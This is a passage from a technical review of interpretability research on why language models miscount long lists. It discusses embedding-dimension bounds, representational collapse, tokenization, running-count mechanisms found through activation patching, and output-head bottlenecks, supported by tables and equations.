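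Some pair of words must therefore be at least this close. If the whole network magnifies differences by a factor of at most $(HK_1K_2)^L$, its outputs for the two sequences differ by at most $(HK_1K_2)^L\delta$. The correct answers differ by $N$, so at least one output is wrong by at least $\frac{1}{2}\left(N - (HK_1K_2)^L\delta\right)$, which is the bound.

With $d = 2$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the denominator is $100 - 1 = 99$. If the numerator is also 99, some sequence with $N = 100$ produces an error of at least 49. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 150{,}000$, the denominator is about 0.0029, so the bound becomes $N/2$ minus 343 times the numerator. Even with a numerator of 1, the bound is positive only when $N$ exceeds 686. The numerator is also multiplied at each layer. With 36 layers, two heads in each, and $K_1 = K_2 = R = 1$, it is $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, so $N$ would have to exceed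 47 trillion. Unless the constants are very small, the bound sets no useful limit for a model of this size.

At a fixed dimension $d$, $m^{1/d}$ grows with the vocabulary size $m$. At $d = 2$, it rises from 100 to 1,000 as the vocabulary goes from 10,000 to a million, which shrinks the subtracted term and strengthens the error bound. Yehudai and colleagues mistakenly write that $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows, making the denominator vanish and the error bound dominate. It approaches 1 when $d$ grows instead, and then the subtracted term grows without limit and the bound becomes uninformative. Their conclusion that the dimension should grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary still holds, but this condition is easy to meet, since for 150,000 words the denominator is already below 1 at $d = 18$.

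The proof has a further gap. It treats attention as uniform, which is right for a run of identical words but not for a different word at the end. The theorem sets no limit on the matrices that determine attention scores, so a head could pull two very similar words apart by making its scores very large. Behrens and colleagues describe a construction with just four dimensions for any vocabulary, provided that the scores can grow with it. I.e. the bound makes sense for networks whose attention scores stay moderate, and not for transformers in general. (The paper's other theorems concern the most frequent element, where the network has to compare all the counts at once.)

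### What networks learn in practice

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32. With ordinary softmax attention and no start token, the networks came close to 100% accuracy only when the dimension and the number of hidden neurons both exceeded 32. With a start token, a network with two hidden neurons reached 99.9%, and its attention weight on the start token varied with the count, as relation-based counting requires.

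Some networks with fewer than 32 dimensions were also nearly perfect. Because counts are whole numbers, small errors from overlapping vectors disappear when the network picks the nearest count. But these networks are much simpler than a language model. They have no causal mask or position information, and most have a single layer.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error relative to the expected count rose with vocabulary size until the networks did no better than guessing the average. Adding dimensions, layers or heads delayed this but did not prevent it. In the abstract, they report a strict drop when the vocabulary size exceeds the dimension, but they describe the results as a steady decline, which fits gradual crowding better than a threshold. Each network trained for only 3,000 steps, so a poor score may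 reflect the short training rather than a limit of the architecture. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones, even with the same vocabulary.

They also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on arrays of 5 to 30 numbers. Errors grew with length in all four, much more in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 than in Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5. But the arrays contained only two, four or eight distinct numbers, while the models have thousands of dimensions, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when there are more distinct items than dimensions. The prompts stated the length of the array, so a model with the right proportion could have multiplied it by the length. A missing total therefore can't fully explain the errors, although the multiplication may also have failed.

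### Long runs of the same token

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, identify two ways a transformer can lose information from a long input before it reaches the last position. The first is representational collapse. They prove that if two sequences are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final vectors get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, assuming position information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, when a sequence of about 50 ones was extended by one digit, the vectors before and after were almost as close as the number format allows. With varied digits, this took a longer sequence.

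Precision matters here because the start token's share of attention falls by only 0.0004, from 1/51 to 1/52, when a list of 50 grows by one. Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. If a single vector entry held $1/c$ in this format, some neighbouring counts above 180 would round to the same value. But a model can spread a count over many entries, so this is not a hard limit, and Claude Opus 4 counts about 600 letters.

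Barbero and colleagues suggest breaking up the run with other tokens. In a copying test, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. But collapse alone doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 counts so much further with commas than with section signs, since both break up the run.

The second effect is over-squashing, in which the final vector becomes insensitive to particular input tokens. Barbero and colleagues bound this sensitivity by a sum over the routes from a token to the last position, weighting each route by the attention along it. The causal mask allows only forward routes, so earlier tokens have more of them. With two attention layers and five tokens, the first token has five routes to the end (one through each position) and the last token has one. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a sequence of ones ending in a zero, it started to wrongly answer "one" at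 about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first.

If later items count for less, the total should be too low. But the sum is an upper limit, and Barbero and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed when they derive it. They acknowledge that models learn to attend more to recent tokens, which works in the opposite direction. Neither effect explains why Gemini 3.7 Flash's counts are so often off by exactly 100.

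### Tokens that do not match the items

Tokenization can hide individual items before the model's first layer. If "abaa" is a single token, its embedding need not encode that it contains three a's, so the model has this information only if it has learned it. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this effect by writing the same strings of a's and b's in four formats. When the letters run together, a token usually covers two to four of them. With spaces or commas between them, each letter tends to share a token with its separator. When quotation marks are added as well, each letter gets its own token. The table shows the percentage of direct answers in which GPT-4o mini gave the right number of a's.

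| Format | 10–20 letters | 20–30 letters | 30–40 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 15.8 | 7.9 |

Separating the letters clearly helps in short strings but hardly at all in longer ones. The effect also depends on the letter. For b's in strings of 20 to 30 letters, accuracy rose from 14% to 30% with separate tokens. Merged tokens therefore seem to cause some of the errors, but most errors on long strings remain without them when the model doesn't write out its steps. When it does, separate tokens help far more. The formats also differ in length and punctuation, which may account for some of the gain.

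Words in a list raise the opposite problem, since one item may take several tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues found that all seven of their models counted random strings such as "7nyh5" better than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the strings take about four times as many tokens per item. This suggests that extra tokens per item don't make counting harder. The next table gives the number of tokens in one example list of 11 items for each condition, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B averaged over all list lengths from 3 to 15.

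| Items | Tokens in an 11-item list | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 11 | 70 |
| Words from several languages | 21 | 45 |
| Words from one foreign language | 23 | 70 |
| Rare English words | 31 | 75 |
| Random strings | 49 | 92 |

Accuracy does not fall as the number of tokens rises. The mixed-language lists are by far the hardest to count, though they have fewer tokens than three of the other four kinds. So more tokens per item do not in themselves make a list harder to count. But random strings also look very different from one another, which may make them easier to keep apart, and this could hide a real drop in accuracy from the extra tokens. The test also does not cover merged items, because spaces separate the items in every list.

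Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether Qwen 32B counts items or the chunks between spaces by including one two-word item, such as "new york", in each list. On lists with an even number of items, the model gave the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of chunks at most 12.5% of the time. They take the results for odd lengths as evidence against chunk counting too, because the model answered 12 for 85% of the lists with 11 items. But those lists have 12 chunks, and 12 is also the model's usual wrong answer for 11 items, so this result can't show whether the model was counting chunks.

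### Whether attention spreads too thinly or too narrowly

Attention could also fail by concentrating on a few items and giving the rest little or no weight. Venkatesh tested for this by measuring entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its weight more evenly. He compared a list of ten apples with the same list after replacing one apple with a banana. In Llama-3.2-1B, which outputs 8 for the ten apples, the average entropy over the list was 2.17 with all apples and 2.13 with the banana. (Ten equal weights would give 2.30 in natural logarithms.) The other four models also showed almost no difference, and Venkatesh concludes that attention does not explain the failure.

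The comparison is weaker than it looks because all five models also miscount the nine apples in the banana list, and Llama-3.2-1B again answers 8. Similar entropy on two prompts that the models get wrong cannot show that attention is sound on either. It is more useful to compare models. Qwen2.5-7B counts the ten apples correctly with an entropy of 2.13, close to that of Llama-3.2-1B. This makes a general collapse of attention unlikely, but an average over all layers could still hide differences in a few heads that matter.

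An even spread of attention is also consistent with the problem of proportions, because even attention is what turns a total into a share. The information that could restore the total is in the weight on the start token, which Venkatesh left out of the measurement. He reports that this token receives more attention than any other at every layer of all five models. Measuring whether the start token's share of attention changes with the number of apples would test the start-token method more directly.

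A list of ten words is also too short to show whether attention is spread too thin over hundreds of items. Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler in front of short lists, and the accuracy of Qwen 32B fell from 100% to 90% for five items and from 5% to 0% for 13. The model almost always fails on 13 items even without the filler, so a long prompt isn't what makes that list hard. But the filler contains nothing to count, so, as they point out, it doesn't test whether attention can keep many items apart when all of them matter.

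## The view that models keep a running count as they read

A model that counted as it read would not have to distinguish hundreds of items once it reached the question. Its representation of the tenth "apple" would encode 10, the next would encode 11, and the last would encode the total. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that this happens. The experiments mainly use Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and lists of one to nine fruit names. The main tests repeat one fruit, as in "apple, apple, apple", with the question either before or after the list.

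### Reading a number from one item

Hasani and colleagues found the logit lens and the tuned lens too noisy for numbers. They then built CountScope, a tool that uses the model itself to decode an activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the activations at the sixth apple in a list of nine encode. The researcher runs the model on the list and saves those activations. Next, the researcher runs the model on a short prompt, which contains one placeholder item and a question about how many items there are, and replaces the activations at the placeholder with the saved ones. The right answer to the short prompt is 1. If the model answers 6, that number must have come from the saved activations, because nothing else has changed.

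CountScope has no weights to fit, so unlike a linear probe, it can't learn to produce a number from labelled examples. It also shows that the model can use the information in the activation, at least in the short prompt.

When the question came before the list, the model gave the right position a probability of 1.00 for each of the first five apples, 0.96 for the sixth, 0.94 for the seventh, and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. For the ninth apple, the answer 1 got a probability of 0.08 and the answer 8 only 0.02. This suggests that the transplant sometimes failed to override the short prompt, because a vague count should have produced errors at neighbouring numbers. The pattern was similar when the words appeared in short sentences ("Keyword: apple. Repeat: apple."), where the right position got an average probability of 0.81 and each wrong number about 0.02.

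### Which part of the prompt the answer depends on

An item can carry a number that the model never uses when it answers about the original list. Hasani and colleagues therefore also changed activations in the original prompt, and measured the effect with a causal influence score:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P^{*}(\tilde r) - P(\tilde r)\big) + \big(P(r') - P^{*}(r')\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ and $P^{*}$ are probabilities before and after the change, $r'$ is the original answer, and $\tilde r$ is the answer the hypothesis predicts. A complete switch from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ scores 1. But a change that only removes the original answer can score 0.5 even if the predicted one never appears, so interpreting a middling score also requires checking $P^{*}(\tilde r)$.

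In tests where the question came after the list, swapping the list activations between two prompts with different numbers of items scored 0.61, while swapping the question activations scored 0.02. This suggests that the relevant information is in the list, but the result would be the same however the model counted. A model that kept no running count and added up the items only when it reached the question would also answer according to the swapped list.

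Erasing single items is more informative. When Hasani and colleagues set the last item's activations to zero, the probability of the right number fell by 0.95, the largest drop for any item. This difference between items counts against the view that the model simply adds them up at the end, because erasing the third item should then lower the probability as much as erasing the ninth. The size of the drop alone proves little, since a model that missed one item would also give a wrong number.

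Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model looks for the largest number anywhere in the list rather than just copying the last item's number. They swapped the final items of two lists of different lengths. When a list of five apples received the last item of a list of eight, the model tended to give 8. When the list of eight received the last item of the list of five, it tended to give 7, the highest number left in the list. This is a tendency in prompts that put the question first, not a general rule. In those prompts, the influence score is 0.54 when the incoming item has the higher number and 0.25 when it has the lower one. With the question last, the scores are 0.11 and 0.05.

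### Continuing from another list's total

If each item updates the number carried by the items before it, changing the early numbers should change all the later ones. Hasani and colleagues tested this by moving the last $k$ items of a source list onto the first $k$ items of a target list. Take a source of five apples and a target of four, with $k = 2$. The two moved items carry 4 and 5. If the model continues from there, the remaining two apples carry 6 and 7, and the answer is 7, although the text still shows four apples. In general, the predicted answer is

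$$\tilde r = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k.$$

The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* gives the probability of this answer after the change for Qwen2.5 7B and a Llama 3 model of similar size.

| Items moved | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
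| 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

When the question comes first and two or three items are moved, both models clearly continue from the source list's total. This is the paper's best evidence for a running count, since a model that counted the text afresh would answer 4 in the example. Part of the success with three items is automatic, though, because a source list of exactly three predicts the same answer that the target would have given.

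Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that it updates the latest number without going back over earlier items. The first row of the table doesn't fit this, because moving one item should be enough for a memoryless counter. Qwen2.5 still has an influence score of 0.23 in that row, but all of it comes from damage to the original answer. The effect also mostly disappears when the question comes last. In that order, nothing prompts the model to count while it reads, and it may get its answer in some other way.

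Hasani and colleagues could also change an item's number without using a second list. They subtracted the average activation at the third position from the average at the sixth, then added the difference to the activation of the third apple in a list, in layers 21 to 26. The answer tended to shift by three, and shifts of one to four had influence scores between 0.60 and 0.85. Differences computed from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, giving the intended answer in 54% to 81% of cases, so the number does not depend much on which word the item is.

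### Transplants in longer lists

Dai and Fan tested the same idea on longer lists of letters, in newer and larger open models. They ran each model separately on a donor list and a recipient list, then overwrote the activations of the recipient's last eight to twelve items with those of the donor's last items, from layer 8 upward (layer 5 in gpt-oss-120b). They left the recipient's text unchanged and added a few more items to the end. Suppose the recipient has 20 letters, the donor has 30, and three more letters follow. A model that continues from the copied activations answers 33, while one that goes back to the text answers 23.

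On pairs that Dai and Fan had not used to set up the method, gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the donor-based answer in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. The controls strengthen this evidence. Writing the recipient's own activations back changed nothing. When the transplanted items came from earlier in the donor's list, the models continued from the count at that earlier point, so the window was not passing on the donor's total length. Gemma's nine successes were exactly the cases in which the transplanted count was no higher than the recipient's own. Above that, its answers were off by one to several items.

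In gpt-oss-20b, windows of one, two or four items carried none of the count. This result and the failure to move a single apple's count in Qwen2.5 suggest that the running count is spread over several recent items and that the model rebuilds it from them at each step.

Dai and Fan also shifted the count at the item positions without using a donor list. They found the few directions in which the activation at the newest item mainly changes as a list grows. They then replaced the part of each item's activation in those directions with the corresponding part from an item up to eight places earlier or later. If the answer followed the shift completely, it would change by one for each place.

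The answer moved by 0.52 per place in Gemma 4 26B, 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, each at a layer near the middle of the network. Random shifts of the same size did not push the answer in the intended direction at these layers. In the other three models (Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B), the answer moved by at most 0.07 per place. Dai and Fan tried only four layers in each model, so they may have missed the right one. The test shows that the answer depends on a running count in three of the six models, but only partly.

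Past a model's counting capacity, the same shifts moved the answer by at most 0.1 per place. The transplants and shifts therefore explain how counting works only within that capacity. They show that the running count stops having much effect on the answer beyond it, but they don't explain why this happens.

A running count explains why the model's answers are wrong by the same amount over long runs of list lengths. Dai and Fan put the question before the list, so a list of 61 letters starts with the same tokens as a list of 60. Because of the causal mask, the activations at those shared letters are also the same, apart from numerical noise. If the count goes wrong by one at the sixtieth letter, it should stay off by one in every longer list. But in nearly all scans the model also makes isolated mistakes and is right again at greater lengths. An error in the running count would not correct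 itself like that, so those mistakes probably arise after the list, when the model produces its answer.

### The commas carry numbers too

When Hasani and colleagues applied CountScope to the commas, the model gave 4 for the third comma with probability 0.95 and 9 for the eighth with probability 1.00. The first comma was an exception, for which it gave 1. A comma thus mostly carries the number of the item after it, and near the end of the list it does so more reliably than the item itself.

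To test whether the model relies on these numbers, they replaced the activations at every comma with those at the first. The probability of the right answer fell by 0.26 for three identical items, by 0.83 for five, and by at least 0.97 for six or more. They call the commas a shortcut because the model can track the regular punctuation instead of the fruits.

Not every model needs this shortcut. Without any separators, Qwen2.5 counted 97% to 100% of the repeated-fruit lists correctly, slightly more than with commas, while Llama 3 fell from 94% to between 19% and 25%. But Qwen2.5 got only 8% right when random other separators replaced only some of the commas, so irregular separators seem to do more harm than missing ones, at least in this model.

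This helps explain why capacity depends so much on how a list is written, since a counter that uses commas should get worse without them. In all six open models that Dai and Fan tested, capacity dropped when only spaces separated the letters, from 75 to 33 in Gemma 4 26B and from 32 to 11 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Does the number of layers limit the count?

Hasani and colleagues suggest why the counter fails at larger numbers. They repeated the CountScope test but transferred activations only up to a certain layer, and the model computed the remaining layers from the short prompt. They could recover small numbers by transferring about five layers, and the numbers up to 9 appeared one after another by about layer 16. They infer that larger counts need deeper layers, so a model with more layers can count further. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) start from the same claim in *Mechanistic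 Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, where they propose splitting long lists into parts.

The numbers are at least plausible for Qwen2.5 7B itself. If eight further counts take 11 layers, the remaining 11 layers would bring the limit to about 17, and Dai and Fan measured a capacity of 12. The claim fits the measurements much less well across models. The table lists the six open models by depth, with the capacities Dai and Fan measured for direct answers in their own runs.

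| Model | Layers | Counting capacity | Items per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 36 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30 | 75 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 48 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 40 | 42 | 1.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 54 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |

The deepest of the six models has the lowest capacity, and the rank correlation between layers and capacity is −0.26. Six models are too few to show that depth is irrelevant, and they differ in many other ways. But capacity also varies a lot when depth stays the same. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of layers (80) and parameters, but their capacities in the catalogue are 16 and 27. Llama 3.3 70B's capacity drops from 32 to 8 when section signs replace the commas. If depth sets a ceiling, these models fail well below it.

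The architecture also doesn't require a layer for every additional item. A network can add up neighbouring pairs in one step, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, which covers 1,024 items in ten steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a related result, that depth growing with the logarithm of the input length is enough to recognise any regular language. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, such as whether the number of apples is even. A trained model may use a less efficient method.

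The order in which the numbers appear could also arise because larger numbers are easier to overwrite. When Hasani and colleagues transfer only the lower layers, the upper layers still process a prompt containing a placeholder and may overwrite the transplanted number. Dai and Fan's probe results fit this explanation better than the depth limit, because the probes predict the running count at the item positions with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 at all four depths tested, the shallowest of which is a quarter of the way through the network.

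Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Getting to the Point* (2026) describes a similar patching test on pictures, in which Qwen2.5-VL 7B seemed to need more layers for more objects, while the 3B version used about the same number of layers for every count above one. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models use no more of their depth on hard tasks than on easy ones, which is indirect evidence against longer lists needing more layers.

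### A tally or a place in the list

In a list of identical items, the sixth item is also in sixth place, so CountScope and most of the other tests can't distinguish a running count of the items from their position in the list.

The model is at least not reading its count from the token's position in the whole prompt. When Dai and Fan transplanted windows from donors with the same count as the recipient but different padding, gpt-oss-20b's answer stayed the same in all eight cases. Token position does affect how well a transplant works, since exact transfers became more common when they used padding to bring the recipient's positions closer to the donor's.

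A stricter test is to scatter the items so that they no longer form a list. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid short records in passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B how many there were. A linear probe at the end of each record predicted how many had appeared so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. But when they matched each activation to the closest of ten average activations, one for each count, they got the right count only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. The signal is much noisier than in the short fruit lists.

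The answer didn't seem to depend on the last record's number either. In a test modelled on that of Hasani and colleagues, Shan and colleagues steered the activations there towards a higher or lower number, but the answer did not reliably move in the intended direction. They used only ten prompts per model, each with three records, and took the steering directions from a probe, which may have picked the wrong ones. Instead, a group of attention heads at the answer position spread their attention over most of the records. Disabling 32 of these heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 55% of the true count, compared with 4% for random heads in the same layers. In Gemma, disabling six changed it by 25%, compared with 6%.

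So in long text these models appear to gather information from all the records at the end. This makes it doubtful that models generally count with the kind of counter found in "apple, apple, apple". It doesn't rule out a running count, though, since a model that searches for the largest number also has to look at many items.

The numbers encoded at the commas suggest that the model tracks position in the list rather than keeping a tally. By the third comma the model has read three apples, but that comma encodes 4, the position of the next item. Hasani and colleagues found that in lists with several kinds of fruit, grouped by kind, the number usually restarts at each new kind, so it isn't simply the position in the whole list. It fits best as a position within the current run of items. Models can pass this number from item to item, and some use it to answer. In a list of identical items it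 equals the count, but none of these experiments shows a tally that increases only when the model reads the thing it has to count.

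## The view that the count is intact and the output stage loses it

Whether a model keeps a running count or gathers up the items at the end, it still has to turn the result into a number. Ait Hou and colleagues, Garcia and Venkatesh attribute many errors to this last step, mainly because a probe can often read the right count when the model is about to give the wrong one.

Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to the vector the output head receives for each of their 520 lists of common words, and scored it separately on the held-out lists the model had miscounted. They fitted a second probe to the same vectors to predict the number the model actually gave. The table shows percentages.

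| Model | Model right, all lists | Probe finds true count, model wrong | Probe finds model's answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89 | 86 | 44 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 40 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | 90 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 96 | 76 |

On wrong answers, the probe still recovers the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, a probe is right on about 7% of the lists, and always guessing the most common true count among the errors would be right 11% to 26% of the time. On lists of 15 items, Qwen 32B is always wrong, while the probe is right 93% of the time.

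The last column seems to show that the vectors favour the right count over the wrong one, but that holds only for this kind of probe.

A regression fits a model's answers poorly when the model answers 12 for both 11 and 12 items, because the regression's prediction would have to stay flat between those counts and then jump. The output head uses the same kind of vector and produces the wrong answer for 11 items every time.

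Longer numbers pose another problem, because Qwen and Gemma write 10 and above as two tokens. At the position the probe reads, the model only has to produce a "1", whether the answer is 11 or 12. It chooses between them at the next position, which Ait Hou and colleagues examined with the logit lens. On an 11-item list, after the first "1", Qwen 32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" only 0.111. On a sample of miscounted lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, the correct second digit led in the middle layers of both Qwen models and Gemma 27B, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. This fits the view that the count is lost late, although the evidence at this position comes from the lens, not the probe.

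### What an output head needs

A probe can round its estimate to the nearest whole number. An output head can't round, because it only gives each token a score, but it can reach the same result. The whole number $k$ nearest to an estimate $c$ has the smallest squared distance from it, and

$$-\tfrac12 (k-c)^2 = kc - \frac{k^2}{2} - \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

The last term is the same for every $k$, so the head can leave it out and score each number by $kc - k^2/2$. For $c = 7$, the scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 24, 24.5 and 24. If noise shifts the estimate to 7.4, 7 still has the highest score, at 27.3, while 8 scores 27.2.

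To see what this requires of the weights, suppose that each extra item moves the final vector by $v$ from a starting point $h_0$, so that $h = h_0 + cv$. If $u_k$ is the output head's column for the number $k$, the logit of $k$ is

$$u_k \cdot h = u_k \cdot h_0 + c\,(u_k \cdot v).$$

The correct number gets the highest score if $u_k \cdot v$ rises by the same step $a$ from each number to the next and $u_k \cdot h_0$ equals $-ak^2/2$ plus a constant that is the same for every number. Its score is then $a/2$ higher than those of its neighbours.

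A readout therefore depends more on the order and spacing of the number columns along $v$ than on how closely any of them aligns with it. Researchers usually measure alignment with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For example, nine digit columns could have cosines with $v$ of −0.016, −0.012 and so on up to 0.016. The average absolute cosine would be only 0.009, but the columns would be in order. With suitable offsets, the output stage could use them to distinguish every count from 1 to 9, as long as $v$ is long enough for the differences to exceed the noise.

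### Count directions that the output head may not read

In Garcia's main test, the model has to count the animals of one kind, such as cats, in a passage that also mentions other animals. In Qwen3-8B, probes predict the count at the last token with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. But the average cosine between the probe's direction and the output columns for number tokens is at most 0.032 at every layer. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count accurately in a direction that the output head doesn't use.

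The proposed cause is ordinary training, which moves the output column for "3" towards the preceding vector whenever "3" is the next token. Most 3s appear in dates, numbered lists and similar contexts, so the column comes to reflect those contexts and very little counting. In line with this, further training of the nine digit columns on sums such as "3+4=7" left their cosine with the count direction at about 0.01, while training on counting prompts raised it from 0.007 to 0.028.

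Garcia then tried two repairs. The first retrained only the output head's nine digit columns, which have 36,864 parameters. The second left the output head unchanged and trained about 200 times as many parameters, fine-tuning attention in all 36 layers with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model must choose among the nine digits, when it can choose any token, and when it writes freely.

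| Qwen3-8B | Nine digits only | Any token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Digit columns retrained | 60.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention fine-tuned | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

Guessing among nine digits would give 11.1%, so the unmodified model does little better than chance. The 83.1% comes from a mixture of counting animals, counting letters and adding. When Garcia trained and tested on animals alone, free generation reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

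The 0% and 60.3% figures for the retrained columns come from different training runs. For the 0%, Garcia trained the columns only to rank the digits against one another. In a follow-up test, the model produced no digit in its first eight tokens, although the unmodified model almost always did. For the 60.3%, Garcia trained the columns to beat other tokens too, and the right digit scored highest of all tokens 60.3% of the time. Garcia gives no free-generation result for that version, but greedy generation starts with the highest-scoring token, so it should also produce the right digit in those cases, at least on the same prompts. The 0% therefore doesn't show that a repair to the output head must fail when the model writes freely.

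The retrained columns also work much better for some counts than for others.

| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 92 | 100 | 80 | 51 | 40 | 37 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Garcia explains the dip by competition from spaces, line breaks and other common tokens, which outrank the larger digits in the unmodified model. But these figures come from the test that compared only the nine digits, so other tokens could not have affected them. The digit 9 also has the lowest rank and still does better than 4 to 8. A simpler explanation is that a middle count can be confused with close neighbours on both sides, while 1 and 9 have a neighbour on only one side. Noise makes this worse, and the vectors in this task are noisy, with 84% of their variance between prompts with the same count. On plain lists of items, where that share is 56%, the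 same repair raised accuracy among the nine digits from 57.7% to 99.2%.

*The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, reaches the same diagnosis for single-digit counts. They find that the count stays readable through the final layer, but the output head's digit columns are at right angles to it. A probe-guided LoRA update to the output head, which changes about 0.001% of the parameters, raises accuracy by up to 80% across six models. This confirms that a small change to the output head can make the count usable in the model's answer. It doesn't show that the angle caused the original errors, since training on counting examples could help for other reasons.

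### Does a small cosine block the readout?

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine between random directions, ignoring signs, is about $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)} = 0.0125$. Garcia measures 0.013 for random directions and 0.016 for the count, averaged over layers. The count direction is about as close to the number columns as a random direction would be. Garcia sees this as the problem, because the direction that predicts the model's next token has a much higher cosine of 0.115.

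But a random angle needn't prevent a readout. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. An average that ignores signs also can't show whether the digit columns are in the right order along the count direction.

The choice of direction also matters. Some of a probe's weights cancel noise, so the probe's direction may differ from the direction in which activations move as the count grows. The difference between average activations for different counts follows that movement more directly. Using this difference as the direction, Garcia found a cosine of 0.038 in the last layers, three times the random value. Garcia describes this as near random, but the ratio between the next-token direction and the count direction is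 also about three in the comparison meant to show real alignment.

The most direct objection comes from Garcia's own test on ordinary passages, such as a description of a park that mentions several dogs. The cosine is 0.015, as low as on the artificial passages, but Qwen3-8B gives the right count 88.7% of the time without any repair. A small cosine can therefore occur alongside a mostly successful readout, so it can't by itself explain why the model fails on the artificial passages.

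Attention fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. It succeeds without changing the output head, so the original digit columns can produce the right answer when they receive a suitable vector. At layer 2, the probe's direction is no closer to those columns than it was before fine-tuning (0.007, compared with 0.009). Garcia accepts that part of the failure lies upstream, in how attention routes the count to the output. But fine-tuning millions of parameters on counting examples may also teach the model a new way to count, so its success doesn't prove that the old count only needed better routing.

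To support the routing explanation, Garcia cites the rank of the right digit when the output head is applied to the last layer's vector. A comparison of six LoRA variants, each trained once, undermines this measure. Fine-tuning only the feed-forward blocks gave 96% accuracy in free generation, although the right digit ranked 3,384th. Fine-tuning only the attention keys, which help determine where a head attends, moved the digit to first place but gave the lowest accuracy, 49.5%. Under greedy generation, a model must rank the right digit first when it writes it, so the rank of 3,384 must come from some other point, perhaps a token before the digit, and doesn't measure how well the model reads out its answer.

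Another of Garcia's tests inserts the probe's estimate into the output. It adds 100 to the logit of the number that the probe predicts, and accuracy among the nine digits rises to 98.7%, exactly the accuracy of the probe. That has to happen, because a bonus of 100 settles the answer whatever the rest of the network computes. The test measures the probe a second time. (Garcia's test of the majority question uses a smaller bonus of the same kind.)

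### A late layer that changes the answer

If the output head can read a count, something just before it may be distorting the count. Venkatesh looked for this in lists of ten identical words separated by spaces. Three of his five models miscount the words. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. He applied the logit lens before and after each attention block and each MLP. In all three models, the wrong number moves ahead and stays ahead after an MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the network.

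The simplest case is Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. For ten apples, the top-ranked number is 12 going into layer 14 and still 12 after that layer's attention block. The MLP then changes it to 8, which stays top-ranked through the final layer. A probe at layer 14 predicts the length of the list with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong answer.

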